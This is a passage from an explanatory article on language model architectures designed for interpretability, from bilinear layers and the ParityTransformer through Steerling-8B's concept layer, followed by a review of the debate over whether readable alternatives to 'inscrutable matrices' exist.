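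Few existing models have bilinear layers, but Pearce and colleagues converted a finished model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), by gradually removing the nonlinearity in its gated layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the nonlinearity and had the same extra training. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in saying that anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch because deployed models still use gated layers with a nonlinearity. But conversion changes the weights, so reading the converted model is not the same as reading the original.

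Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are also meant to have layers with readable formulas. They put a learned curve on each connection instead of a single number. People can plot each curve, but a network with millions of connections would have millions of curves to read. In their survey of intrinsic interpretability, Gao and colleagues cite evidence that these networks are slow and unstable to train and often do worse than ordinary MLPs as they grow.

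### Features with directions chosen in advance

Bilinear layers don't show what the directions in the residual stream mean, so Pearce and colleagues needed autoencoders. Another option is to build something like an autoencoder into the model, so that each MLP layer receives only a short list of active features. This usually takes too much memory. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions, storing the directions for 32,768 features takes 67 million parameters, and detecting the features takes another 67 million. Adding these to all 24 layers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters would increase its size to 4.5 billion parameters.

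In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) present the ParityTransformer, which calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number instead of storing it. They assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because training can give the directions meanings.

It writes the feature's number in binary and uses the digits to set the sign of each coordinate of the direction. Each coordinate has a fixed selection of binary digits. If an even number of the selected digits are ones, the coordinate is positive, and otherwise it is negative. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and third digits has two ones and is positive, while a coordinate that uses the first and second has only one and is negative. All the coordinates have the same absolute value. The table of selections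 needs only 2,048 rows of 22 bits, and graphics chips can calculate a direction faster than they can load a stored one from memory.

The overlap between two directions is the share of coordinates with matching signs minus the share with opposite signs. The researchers chose the selections using a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that no overlap is larger than about 0.04 with 2,048 dimensions, compared with 0.5 in the triangle of three features. The ParityTransformer still uses superposition, since it has far more features than dimensions, but the directions are known in advance and interfere much less.

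The model also has to find which features are active. Scoring all of them at every token would be slow, so it searches in stages. The stream's 2,048 coordinates serve as the first group of features, and the model keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values. Each of these has a fixed set of "children" among the calculated features. The model scores only those children and keeps the top 32. It then rebuilds a vector from the 48 chosen features and passes it to the MLP. The researchers assign children at random before training, so a calculated feature can be active only when one of its randomly chosen parents is.

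### How readable the ParityTransformer is

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. For most interpretability tests, they compared a larger model with an ordinary model of the same size and similar loss, and fitted sparse autoencoders to the ordinary model. (The ParityTransformer cost several times as much to train.)

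| Test | Result for the ParityTransformer |
|---|---|
| Predicting a property of the text from a few features | Better than the autoencoders |
| Absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a narrower one replaces it | Almost none, and less than in the autoencoders |
| Changing the model's answer by editing up to four features | Fewer edits needed |
| Steering the text towards a concept, on a scale from 0 to 2 | 0.23 at best, against 0.18 |
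| Automatic descriptions of features | Worse than the autoencoders |

The last result matters most for readability, because it concerns whether a written description captures when a feature is active. Both models have low steering scores, although the ParityTransformer's text stayed more fluent under stronger steering.

The editing test used three tasks: predicting who receives an object, choosing a pronoun after an occupation, and completing a year later than the one in the prompt. But the comparison may favour the ParityTransformer. To choose a layer for the pronoun and year tasks, the researchers replaced each MLP's output at every token and looked for the largest effect, but their edits changed only the last token. In the ordinary model, this method selected layer 1 for both tasks. The last token may not yet contain much information about the occupation or the earlier year at such an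 early layer. In the ParityTransformer, the method selected layers 6 and 10. Some of the autoencoders' failures may therefore result from where the researchers made the edits. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts per run.

The design guarantees that only the chosen features reach an MLP, which an autoencoder fitted afterwards can't guarantee. However, the MLP's matrices are still dense and its neurons are still nonlinear, so the features show what enters the layer but not how the layer combines them.

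Attention heads don't have this bottleneck and can use everything in the stream. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before attention. The loss was similar, but the features seemed harder to interpret, so they left it out. They say that researchers know less about how to decompose attention. In the editing test, the ParityTransformer also had its smallest advantage on the task that depends most on attention, predicting who receives an object.

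### Experts with one neuron each

Mixture-of-experts models divide an MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and a gating network chooses a few of them for each token. Developers mainly use this design to save computation, but it may also help interpretability because an expert that runs on fewer inputs may have fewer unrelated functions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts in existing models are less polysemantic than dense MLP layers, and that many specialize in narrow linguistic or semantic tasks.

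Others have designed experts to each have a single meaning. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues kept most neurons inside each expert inactive and made the gating network favour experts with the sparsest activations. They report that, on chess and ordinary text, their model is much more interpretable than dense models and performs similarly.

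Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its nonlinearity. If z is the layer's input and gᵢ is the value that the gating network gives to expert i, the output is

g₁u₁(w₁·z) + g₂u₂(w₂·z) + …,

where wᵢ is the direction that the expert reads and uᵢ is the direction that it writes. The layer has several parallel sets of experts, and only eight experts in each set have gate values other than zero.

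Each expert is a rank-one matrix, like a component in parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues had to train a large separate network to estimate which components matter for a token, but here the model's own gate selects the experts. For fixed gate values, the whole layer is a single matrix. Removing the nonlinearity also improved predictions. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, putting a ReLU back raised the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 18.2 to 21.1.

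Schug tested interpretability in a four-layer model trained on children's stories by recording the gate values for each token in 128 new stories. Tokens with similar gate values often had related meanings, and names, pronouns, punctuation and forms of "to be" formed clusters. For the word "dog" in one sentence, the closest matches included "kitten", "bunny" and "mouse". For "wore", even the closest matches had dissimilar gate values and no apparent connection to the word.

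He also tested whether the choice of experts affects what the model recalls. The training stories often describe turtles as slow, for example. Schug took prompts such as "The turtle was" and replaced the gate values with those from a prompt about another noun. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's adjective. The effect was larger when he replaced the values at the noun than at the last word, and much larger when he replaced them in all layers together.

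These results show that the model reuses combinations of experts in related contexts and that the combinations influence its output. They don't show that a single expert has a single meaning, because Schug didn't examine what individual experts read and write. They also don't explain how the gate chooses experts. That choice changes with the input and now contains the nonlinearity that Schug removed from the neurons. Even a set of 100 experts would allow 186 billion combinations of eight. Predicting the layer's behaviour on a new input would first require understanding the gate, which is now harder to read than the experts.

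### Attention and the residual stream

SoLU, bilinear layers, the ParityTransformer and Schug's experts change only the MLP layers. The experiments described so far still used softmax attention and a single residual stream shared by all the layers. Elhage and colleagues expected even more pressure towards superposition in the stream than in MLP neurons, because nothing in the stream favours one set of directions over another. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) still attributes the difficulty of interpreting MLP layers to superposition in the stream.

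Even when a neuron's meaning is clear, some of its weights may exist only to correct for superposition, the overlap between features in the residual stream. Weight-sparse training addresses this problem more directly than methods that change only the MLP layers, because it also constrains attention and the residual stream.

Some researchers have started to redesign the other parts too. *When Are Two Networks the Same* (2026) combines bilinear MLPs with a form of attention that uses products instead of softmax. Each attention layer is then a polynomial of degree five in its inputs, so researchers can analyse the whole model with the same algebra. But the degrees of successive layers multiply, and twelve bilinear MLP layers alone give a polynomial of degree 4,096. For a deep network, the complete table of coefficients can be too large to write out, although researchers can store it as smaller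 tables, one for each layer, and still calculate some properties of the whole. This lets them compare two networks exactly, but it doesn't give them a short description of either one.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream in two. Attention layers write to one stream and MLP layers write to the other, so a reader can tell which kind of layer produced a piece of information. They also restrict how attention heads exchange information. In models with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads fully independent raised the loss by 8%, and a looser restriction raised it by 2.5%. Features can still overlap within each stream.

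## Routing predictions through named concepts

With a concept layer, developers first choose and name the concepts, then train the model to express its state as amounts of those concepts just before it predicts. Researchers who study the ParityTransformer's features or Schug's experts have to work out what each unit means after training.

Concept bottleneck models applied this idea to classification in 2020. One part of the network scores the input on a list of named concepts, and the rest predicts the answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score how strongly an image shows a hooked beak or a red wing, then use those scores to predict the species. If the prediction step is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept scores. A person who notices a wrong concept score can correct it and recalculate the answer. Training requires examples labelled with the concepts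 as well as the answers.

The known weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept's amount carries information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose the classifier gives "long beak" an amount of 0.91 for every heron and 0.94 for every stork. The prediction step can use this gap to tell the species apart, but a person reading the list sees only two birds with long beaks. Training encourages leakage because any information that improves the answer lowers the loss. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Anyone who changes this concept's amount can correctly calculate the effect on the output, but the concept's name describes only part of what the amount represents.

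Guide Labs, where Madsen and Ismail's team works, released an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B in February 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

### The case for choosing concepts first

Ordinary training doesn't reward a representation that divides into meaningful units. Madsen and colleagues argue that tools that look for such units afterwards may therefore find ones the network doesn't use. They cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features. VPD's components also matched poorly between runs. If developers instead fix the list of concepts before training, every model trained on that list uses the same vocabulary, so people can monitor a chosen concept in a new model without searching for it again.

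The concepts also lie on the path of computation, which is a requirement in the survey of intrinsic interpretability by Gao and colleagues. Because each concept comes with labelled examples, researchers can check whether the model detects it in the examples where it is labelled as present. They have no such labels for the units of a sparse autoencoder. But a concept may not mean the same thing in two models that share a list of concepts, since each model could leak different information through it.

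### Where the concepts come from

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so the company automated the work. A language model tagged each of 44 million short passages with words or phrases for features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the same language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which describe subject matter. A smaller model then assigned these concepts to about 11 billion passages of training text.

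The researchers also tested the names on people. Annotators first saw only the words that were unusually common in the passages assigned to a concept. Across a sample of 100 concepts, they judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55% of ratings and incoherent in 17%. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for human-written names and 2.72 or less for names of related but different concepts.

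The labels on individual passages are less convincing. On new passages, the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 for relevance on a five-point scale, where 2 means a weak connection to the text and 3 a moderate one. The same language model that had written the tags and names gave these scores, although people rated small samples from earlier steps about 0.4 higher than it did. Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from labels that often fit only loosely, so a learned concept may not match its name even without leakage.

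### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which all start out hidden, and at each step it fills in the position where it is most confident. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts often span several words. The concept layer doesn't depend on diffusion, and they also trained ordinary next-token models with the same layer.

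At each position, a large stack of attention and MLP layers, called the backbone, produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Before the unembedding step, Steerling-8B writes h as

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + ε.

Each K is a learned direction for a named concept, and the k in front of it is that concept's amount, between 0 and 1. The U's are directions for about 101,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels, and the u's are their amounts. The residual ε (not the residual stream) is whatever the concepts leave out. In the final version, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts at any position.

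The unembedding step is linear, so each part contributes separately to a token's score. Suppose h has only two numbers, (1.8, 1), and the unembedding matrix's row for the token "loan" is (2, 1).

| Part | Amount | Direction | Share of h | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Banking" | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Rivers" | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
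| Residual | | | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | | | (1.8, 1) | 4.6 |

We can tell without rerunning the model that removing "banking" and keeping everything else fixed would lower the score by exactly 3.6. The attribution graphs from parameter decomposition give only gradient-based estimates of such effects.

### Why an exact split can still mislead

The split is exact partly because the residual is defined as h minus the concepts, so the parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. Random directions with random names would pass the same check. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a split can be exact but "practically vacuous" if most of the prediction comes from the residual.

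The same h can also have several exact splits, because the directions of 33,732 named concepts in 4,096 dimensions must overlap. For the three arrows at 120 degrees, amounts of 0.5, 0 and 0 produce the vector (0.5, 0), and so do amounts of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A token with the row (2, 0) scores 1 in both cases, but the first concept contributes the whole 1 in the first case, while in the second it contributes 1.8 and the others contribute −0.4 each.

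The discovered concepts overlap even more, because the researchers saved memory by building all 101,000 directions from the same 256. Giving each concept its own learned direction spares researchers the search for directions. The directions still overlap, though the researchers say this design avoids superposition. The contributions are therefore only as meaningful as the amounts, which depend on training.

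### How training ties amounts to names

Steerling-8B's main loss measures how well it restores hidden tokens, and three other losses shape the concept layer. The concept loss compares the amounts of named concepts with the labels. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the loss combines a concept's amounts at the passage's hidden positions into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the amounts at three positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, and the loss is lower if the concept is labeled present than if it is labeled absent.

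The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts leave out, which should keep the residual small. Training also drops the residual at random, so the model can't rely on it too much.

The independence loss penalises overlap between the contributions of the named and discovered concepts, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² have zero covariance, even though x determines x². Madsen and colleagues consider a linear measure sufficient because the output step is linear. Such a measure may be enough to separate contributions to a score, but it doesn't show that the two groups of concepts carry different information.

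To limit leakage, the researchers at first replaced the model's amounts for named concepts with the labels themselves, which can't carry extra information about the text. They reduced these replacements to half the time during pretraining and to none by the end of the next stage, because no labels are available when people use the model. The finished model predicts from its own amounts, and the concept loss doesn't stop them from carrying extra information in small differences like the one between the heron and the stork.

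### How well the concepts work

Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, after another 150 billion tokens of training, and after tuning the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretraining | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
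| Share of scores from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between names and tokens, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The low concept loss is weak evidence that the model recognizes concepts, because most concepts are absent from most passages. If a passage has 10 of the 33,732 labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% on new text. An AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing would give 50%. Both figures measure agreement with the automatic labels, and the model may have learned the labels' mistakes too.

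The last measure in the table uses vocabulary projection to find the tokens that each concept's direction promotes, and a language model rates how well those tokens fit the concept's name. A rating of 4 means most of them fit. Pretraining didn't directly reward this match, so the rating is better evidence than the concept loss that the directions suit their names. The judge is again the language model that wrote the names.

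The company also trained a series of smaller models with backbones of 10 million to 5 billion parameters. All four measures improved with training compute in both diffusion and next-token models. At fixed compute, larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping named and discovered concepts separate, while more training text mainly improved the match between names and tokens. Madsen and colleagues conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow, with a fixed reduction in capability.

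The evidence on separation, which the researchers call disentanglement, is mixed. Steerling-8B had an independence loss of 1.55, where lower is better. This was better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on the smaller models' compute, but much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a closer-fitting curve based on their parameters and training tokens. The loss also rose sharply late in pretraining, when the model was relying more on its own amounts and more of the text was hidden. Instruction tuning raised it by 85%, although the technical report's text mistakenly calls this a decrease. Separation therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as on its size.

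### How much bypasses the names

The share of scores that comes from concepts includes both named and discovered concepts. For "loan", the named concepts contribute 3.4, the discovered concept 0.5 and the residual 0.7, so the share is 3.9 out of 4.6, or 85%. It would still be 85% if the named concepts contributed 0.5 and the discovered one 3.4. The 87.6% in the table therefore includes contributions from discovered concepts, which have no names for a person to read. To interpret these concepts, researchers have to label them after training, as they do with an autoencoder's units.

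The residual accounts for the other 12.4%. Even a small residual can decide a prediction. If another token scored 4.2 with no contribution from the residual, the model would predict "loan", which scores 4.6, but would switch to the other token if removing the residual lowered the score of "loan" to 3.9.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared models of about 1 billion parameters with and without a residual, the gap in capability was large enough that they kept the residual. Both results could hold if the residual carries information that those benchmarks seldom test. The company has not found a way to send everything the model needs through its concepts without losing capability.

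### Steering the text with a concept

If a concept has a known direction, it should be easy to make the model write more about that concept. To do this, the researchers add the direction to h at every hidden position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. They add it inside the backbone, before the concept layer, and leave the stored weights unchanged.

The test covered 72 random concepts. For each one, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

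| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' directions. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which never included such additions.

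In short phases of the next training stage, they had the model practise being steered. They added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the matching concepts and favouring words associated with them. In a shorter trial run, this practice raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24. The same run without practice had already raised the concept rating from 1.07 to 1.21, so most of the total rise in that rating came from other changes in training. Even after the full stage, steering only roughly equalled the combined score that prompting had achieved on the earlier model.

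Suppressing a concept by subtracting its contribution lowers the token scores that the concept had raised, but it also raises the scores that the concept had lowered. For a concept about publishing, this promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore made another correction and subtract only the contributions that raise a token's score.

The steering results are the best available evidence of how much the readable step explains. The arithmetic from concepts to scores was exact throughout, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict how the backbone would respond to an added direction. They had to run the model to find out, and then train it to respond better.

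### Who has tested the claims

All the measurements of Steerling-8B described here come from Guide Labs, the company that built it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* presents the model as a diagram of its mathematical operations. The diagram can help others reproduce the design, but it can't show whether the amount the model assigns to a concept reflects what the concept's name means. Guide Labs has released a base model's weights, so outsiders can test this themselves. For example, they could look for leakage by changing the gender of the athletes in a passage and checking whether the amount of "sports" changes, and whether that change affects the prediction.

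### Readable outputs and unreadable weights

The concept layer contains about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the backbone, which has dense matrices, ordinary nonlinearities and no constraint that would make its individual weights readable. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

The concept layer can show that a concept influenced an answer without showing how the model calculated it. Suppose the model completes "48 + 37 =" with "85", and the layer shows that "arithmetic" raised the score of "85". That concept has a single fixed direction, so it favours the same numbers in the same proportions for every sum and can't be what makes the model choose 85 here and 62 for another problem. Other concepts or the residual must carry that information, and the backbone must have done the addition before their amounts were set.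 A reading of the weights would have to explain that calculation, but the concept names mostly describe what a passage is about.

The concept layer therefore supports only limited predictions. Someone who knows the amounts can calculate the scores and how they would change if one amount changed. But finding the amounts for a new input requires running the backbone. In the circuit for closing strings, by contrast, researchers can follow the weights from the opening quotation mark to the score of the closing one.

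Steerling-8B also comes with tools for tracing an output to the prompt and to the training data, but these don't explain the backbone's weights either. One uses gradients to estimate how much each prompt token matters, compared with hiding that token. The other finds training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs describe these passages as the data that "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that they are similar to it.

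The concept layer could still make the backbone easier to study. For language models, Pearce and colleagues had to train autoencoders to get outputs they could explain, but Steerling-8B already has thousands of named outputs at the end of its backbone. Researchers could choose one, such as "banking", and use parameter decomposition or another method to trace how the weights compute its amount, though they would face the same superposition and nonlinearities as in any other dense model.

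## The argument that the difficulty lies in the task and not in the matrices

Every design described so far leaves part of the network unreadable. The concepts in Steerling-8B have names, but its backbone is dense, and most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. Researchers may not have found the right design yet, or perhaps no design would be much easier to read, because any system that predicts human writing well has to store a great deal about the world, and that knowledge is complicated in any form.

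1a3orn (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that substantially more readable alternatives probably don't exist, and that talk of them "distracts people with fake options". The argument has four premises. General intelligence probably needs many simple connected units. Of the systems built this way, those that multiply matrices are the easiest to study. The hard part of reading them comes from the data they learn. And inscrutability describes our minds rather than the object.

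### The case for a different foundation

1a3orn was replying mainly to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone if AI development stays on its current course. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that "we've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". He adds that graphs of a layer's attention don't help if people need to know whether the model was planning to kill them.

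The list gives two separate reasons why nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking. The matrices are opaque, and their contents are probably so alien that they wouldn't translate into human concepts even if people could see past the numbers. The list doesn't propose another architecture, and a new one might solve only the first problem.

The proposal to look elsewhere is clearer in a statement from MIRI. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) said the institute was seeking "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed for transparency from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. Soares added that this did not mean trying to beat modern machine learning on computational grounds.

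Supporters of this approach compare it to computer security. Someone who wants to prove that a program is safe should write it in a way that makes such proofs possible. Proving anything about a finished program is much harder if its writer never had this aim, and every attempt can fail even when the program is tiny. One such program starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A careful designer can keep such problems out of a program, but gradient descent is not set up to avoid them.

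The alternative is less clear. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, pictures a short program with careful comments, but says he doesn't know precisely what Yudkowsky had in mind. Other readers have suggested a system that stores its beliefs in one known format and its goals in another, with a known rule for updating the beliefs. Such a system might hold a billion concepts, too many for anyone to read, but people would know where to find each kind of information and how the system used it.

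### Whether intelligence needs many simple units

1a3orn supports the first premise with evidence from animals and engineering. Animals seem to have become smarter by adding neurons. Humans have large heads even though this makes childbirth more dangerous, and birds, which can't carry much weight, pack smaller neurons into less space. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs to classify images, transcribe speech and translate. Networks of many simple units then overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn says this doesn't prove that intelligence has to work this way, but asks anyone who disagrees what their hypothesis predicts.

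One reply is that evolution works by small changes and can't plan, so it favours designs that function without anyone understanding them. This makes its record weak evidence about what a designer could build. For example, animals evolved legs, but engineers still found wheels useful. Another reply is that computers already consist of vast numbers of simple, uniform transistors, yet people can read the programs that run on them. Intelligence might need many simple units in the hardware but not in the software.

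These replies show that a readable design may be possible, but not that anyone could find it. For example, any ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that gives exactly the same outputs. The tree may be enormous, and for many tasks a method that builds trees directly would probably never find it. Similarly, researchers might one day translate a trained network into a readable program that they could not have written without training the network first.

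In chess, programmers first wrote rules for judging positions, using features that players understood, and these rules worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them. Some of 1a3orn's critics think such rules would have kept improving, though more slowly. But nobody can check this, and chess, with its fixed rules and 64 squares, is a poor guide to the whole of human writing.

A new paradigm may still satisfy 1a3orn's first premise. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that nobody has yet discovered a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. But a brain is a huge network of connected units, and a simple learning method can produce complicated knowledge.

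### Comparisons with brains

The second premise compares matrices with the brain, the only other kind of system known to support general intelligence. Neurons fire at different times, and a connection can become stronger or weaker depending on which of its two neurons fires first. A researcher would have to follow this timing, whereas a transformer computes its layers in a fixed order. In a brain, or an artificial version built from physical parts, it could also take a major effort just to measure the strength of one connection. Anyone with a copy of a digital model can read every weight exactly, change one, and run the model again on the same text.

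Critics reply that nobody knows how to program a network of unsynchronised neurons that works well, so nobody has tried to interpret one, and its timing might be a detail researchers can ignore. This is a fair objection to the claim about timing, but exact access to the weights is still an advantage, and every ablation described so far depends on it.

Brains may still be easier to study in another way, because a map of one brain helps more with the next brain than a map of one artificial network helps with the next network. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, has a specific job and sits in roughly the same place in different people, and even in different species. Genes largely determine the long-range wiring before birth, and later learning mostly changes connection strengths and some local wiring. In an artificial network, training can put a function almost anywhere,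 duplicate it or spread it over several layers, and a second training run may put it somewhere else.

People disagree about how far this goes. The cerebral cortex seems less specialised than older structures, and smarter animals tend to have more tissue of this kind, so intelligence may need flexibility that limits how modular a brain can be. But people often exaggerate how flexible the cortex is. Recovery after a stroke comes largely from surviving neurons at the edge of the damaged area, not from distant ones taking over. Still, stable wiring doesn't guarantee stable functions, since an artificial network with fixed wiring can learn very different functions through changes in its weights alone.

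The comparison with the brain gives designers a reason to try networks divided into fixed parts. It is weaker evidence that these networks would be readable, because we can know where the brain does something without knowing how, and nobody can read a person's knowledge from the strengths of their synapses.

### Keeping predictions and goals apart

This idea is compatible with most of 1a3orn's argument, because designers can build such divisions out of ordinary matrices and 1a3orn doesn't claim that current systems are as readable as possible. One option is to separate a world model, which predicts what will happen, from a value function, which estimates how desirable each outcome is. Each might be opaque, but someone who wants to know the system's goals could concentrate on the value function. If the world model had 99 billion weights and the value function 1 billion, that would leave 1%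 of the weights to study.

The actual reduction in work could be smaller. If the value function takes the world model's internal activations as input, understanding what it assigns high value to also requires understanding what those activations represent.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already has a division of this kind. *Limits to legibility* notes that people can follow the program's search through possible moves, because each step is a position on the board. But a neural network judges how promising each position is, and that judgement depends on experience from a huge number of games. AlphaGo could therefore show people part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part". The division tells researchers where the unreadable part is but doesn't make it easier to read, and anyone who hopes to study what a system values would need to read that part.

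### What the training data requires

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which 1a3orn thinks probably holds even if the first two are false. A model of images can build up from lines to curves to eyes and faces. Language covers a wider range, because people can write about anything that exists, might exist or could not exist. 1a3orn therefore predicts that a machine-learning model of any design that predicts text as well as a transformer will also be very hard to interpret at first.

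Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, reached a similar view by asking where a system would store a fact such as "tires are usually black". If programmers write such facts into the source code, the code becomes too long and complicated for anyone to understand, because there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and black ones change colour when they get muddy. If they don't, the source code must define a learning algorithm that discovers these facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the algorithm that trained GPT-3 was too, and the resulting model is still hard to understand.

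A readable notation doesn't solve this problem. Researchers often present diagrams of causes and effects as an interpretable alternative to neural networks. In a standard example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, points out that the mathematics doesn't use the words "season" or "sprinkler". The same code could describe how exercise and room temperature affect sleep. Without the labels, someone would have to work out what each part stands for, as they would with a neuron. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

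Wentworth's title is stronger than this argument supports, because the number of unlabelled parts also matters. A method that needs 5 parts to solve a problem is easier to read than one that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but a person can't read either if they need a trillion and a quadrillion. Textbook diagrams show causal models of small problems, so they are little guide to what a causal model of everything people write about would look like.

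A proof by Shane Legg, which Wyeth cites, also bears on the premise. It shows that a predictor able to learn sequences up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Wyeth applies the proof to the trained language model, which learns from its prompt, and not to the simple procedure that trained it.

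The theorem sets a minimum complexity for predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Human writing is a small fraction of possible sequences, so the theorem doesn't determine how complex a good model of it has to be. It also sets no maximum, so a model could be far more complex than necessary.

Most of the replies to the third premise fit in that gap. Superposition and interference weights make models hard to read, but they are not facts about tyres or anything else in the training text. Small changes in training can affect how tidy the weights are. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, based on either their squares or their absolute values. A penalty on absolute values is much better at pushing small weights all the way to zero, for the same reason that VPD's importance loss uses a low exponent.

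People who expect such changes to help may also accept that the subject matter sets a minimum difficulty, and that a design too simple to represent the subject will predict badly. They disagree with 1a3orn about how far above that minimum current models are.

### Star tables and weight matrices

For the fourth premise, 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations, calls the movements of the stars inscrutable, and recommends a different method. That would have been bad advice, because Johannes Kepler used those tables to discover his laws. The movements seemed inscrutable because the astronomer lacked the ideas needed to explain them.

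This is a good argument against giving up on existing models, and researchers have made progress since people began to call the matrices inscrutable. But the analogy doesn't hold for choosing a design. Brahe's tables were measurements of the planets' motions, which nobody could change and which turned out to follow simple laws. Weights are the system itself, and developers can train a different model. The existing model may also have no simple laws to find.

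Even if nothing is inscrutable in principle, some objects take people much longer to understand than others. A program with meaningless variable names and thousands of redundant lines is harder to follow than a tidy program that does the same thing. This difference in difficulty depends on how people read, but also on how the two programs are written.

### Necessary content and avoidable encoding

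Two things make a model hard to read. One is its content, meaning the knowledge and procedures that any model would need to do the task equally well. The other is the extra complexity in how a particular model encodes that content.

A very small network shows that the encoding can vary while the content stays the same. Take a function with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it:

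y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first neuron responds when only the first input is on, and the second neuron responds when only the second is on. A network with four neurons can compute the same function:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) − 2 ReLU(0.5x₁ + x₂).

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Output of both networks |
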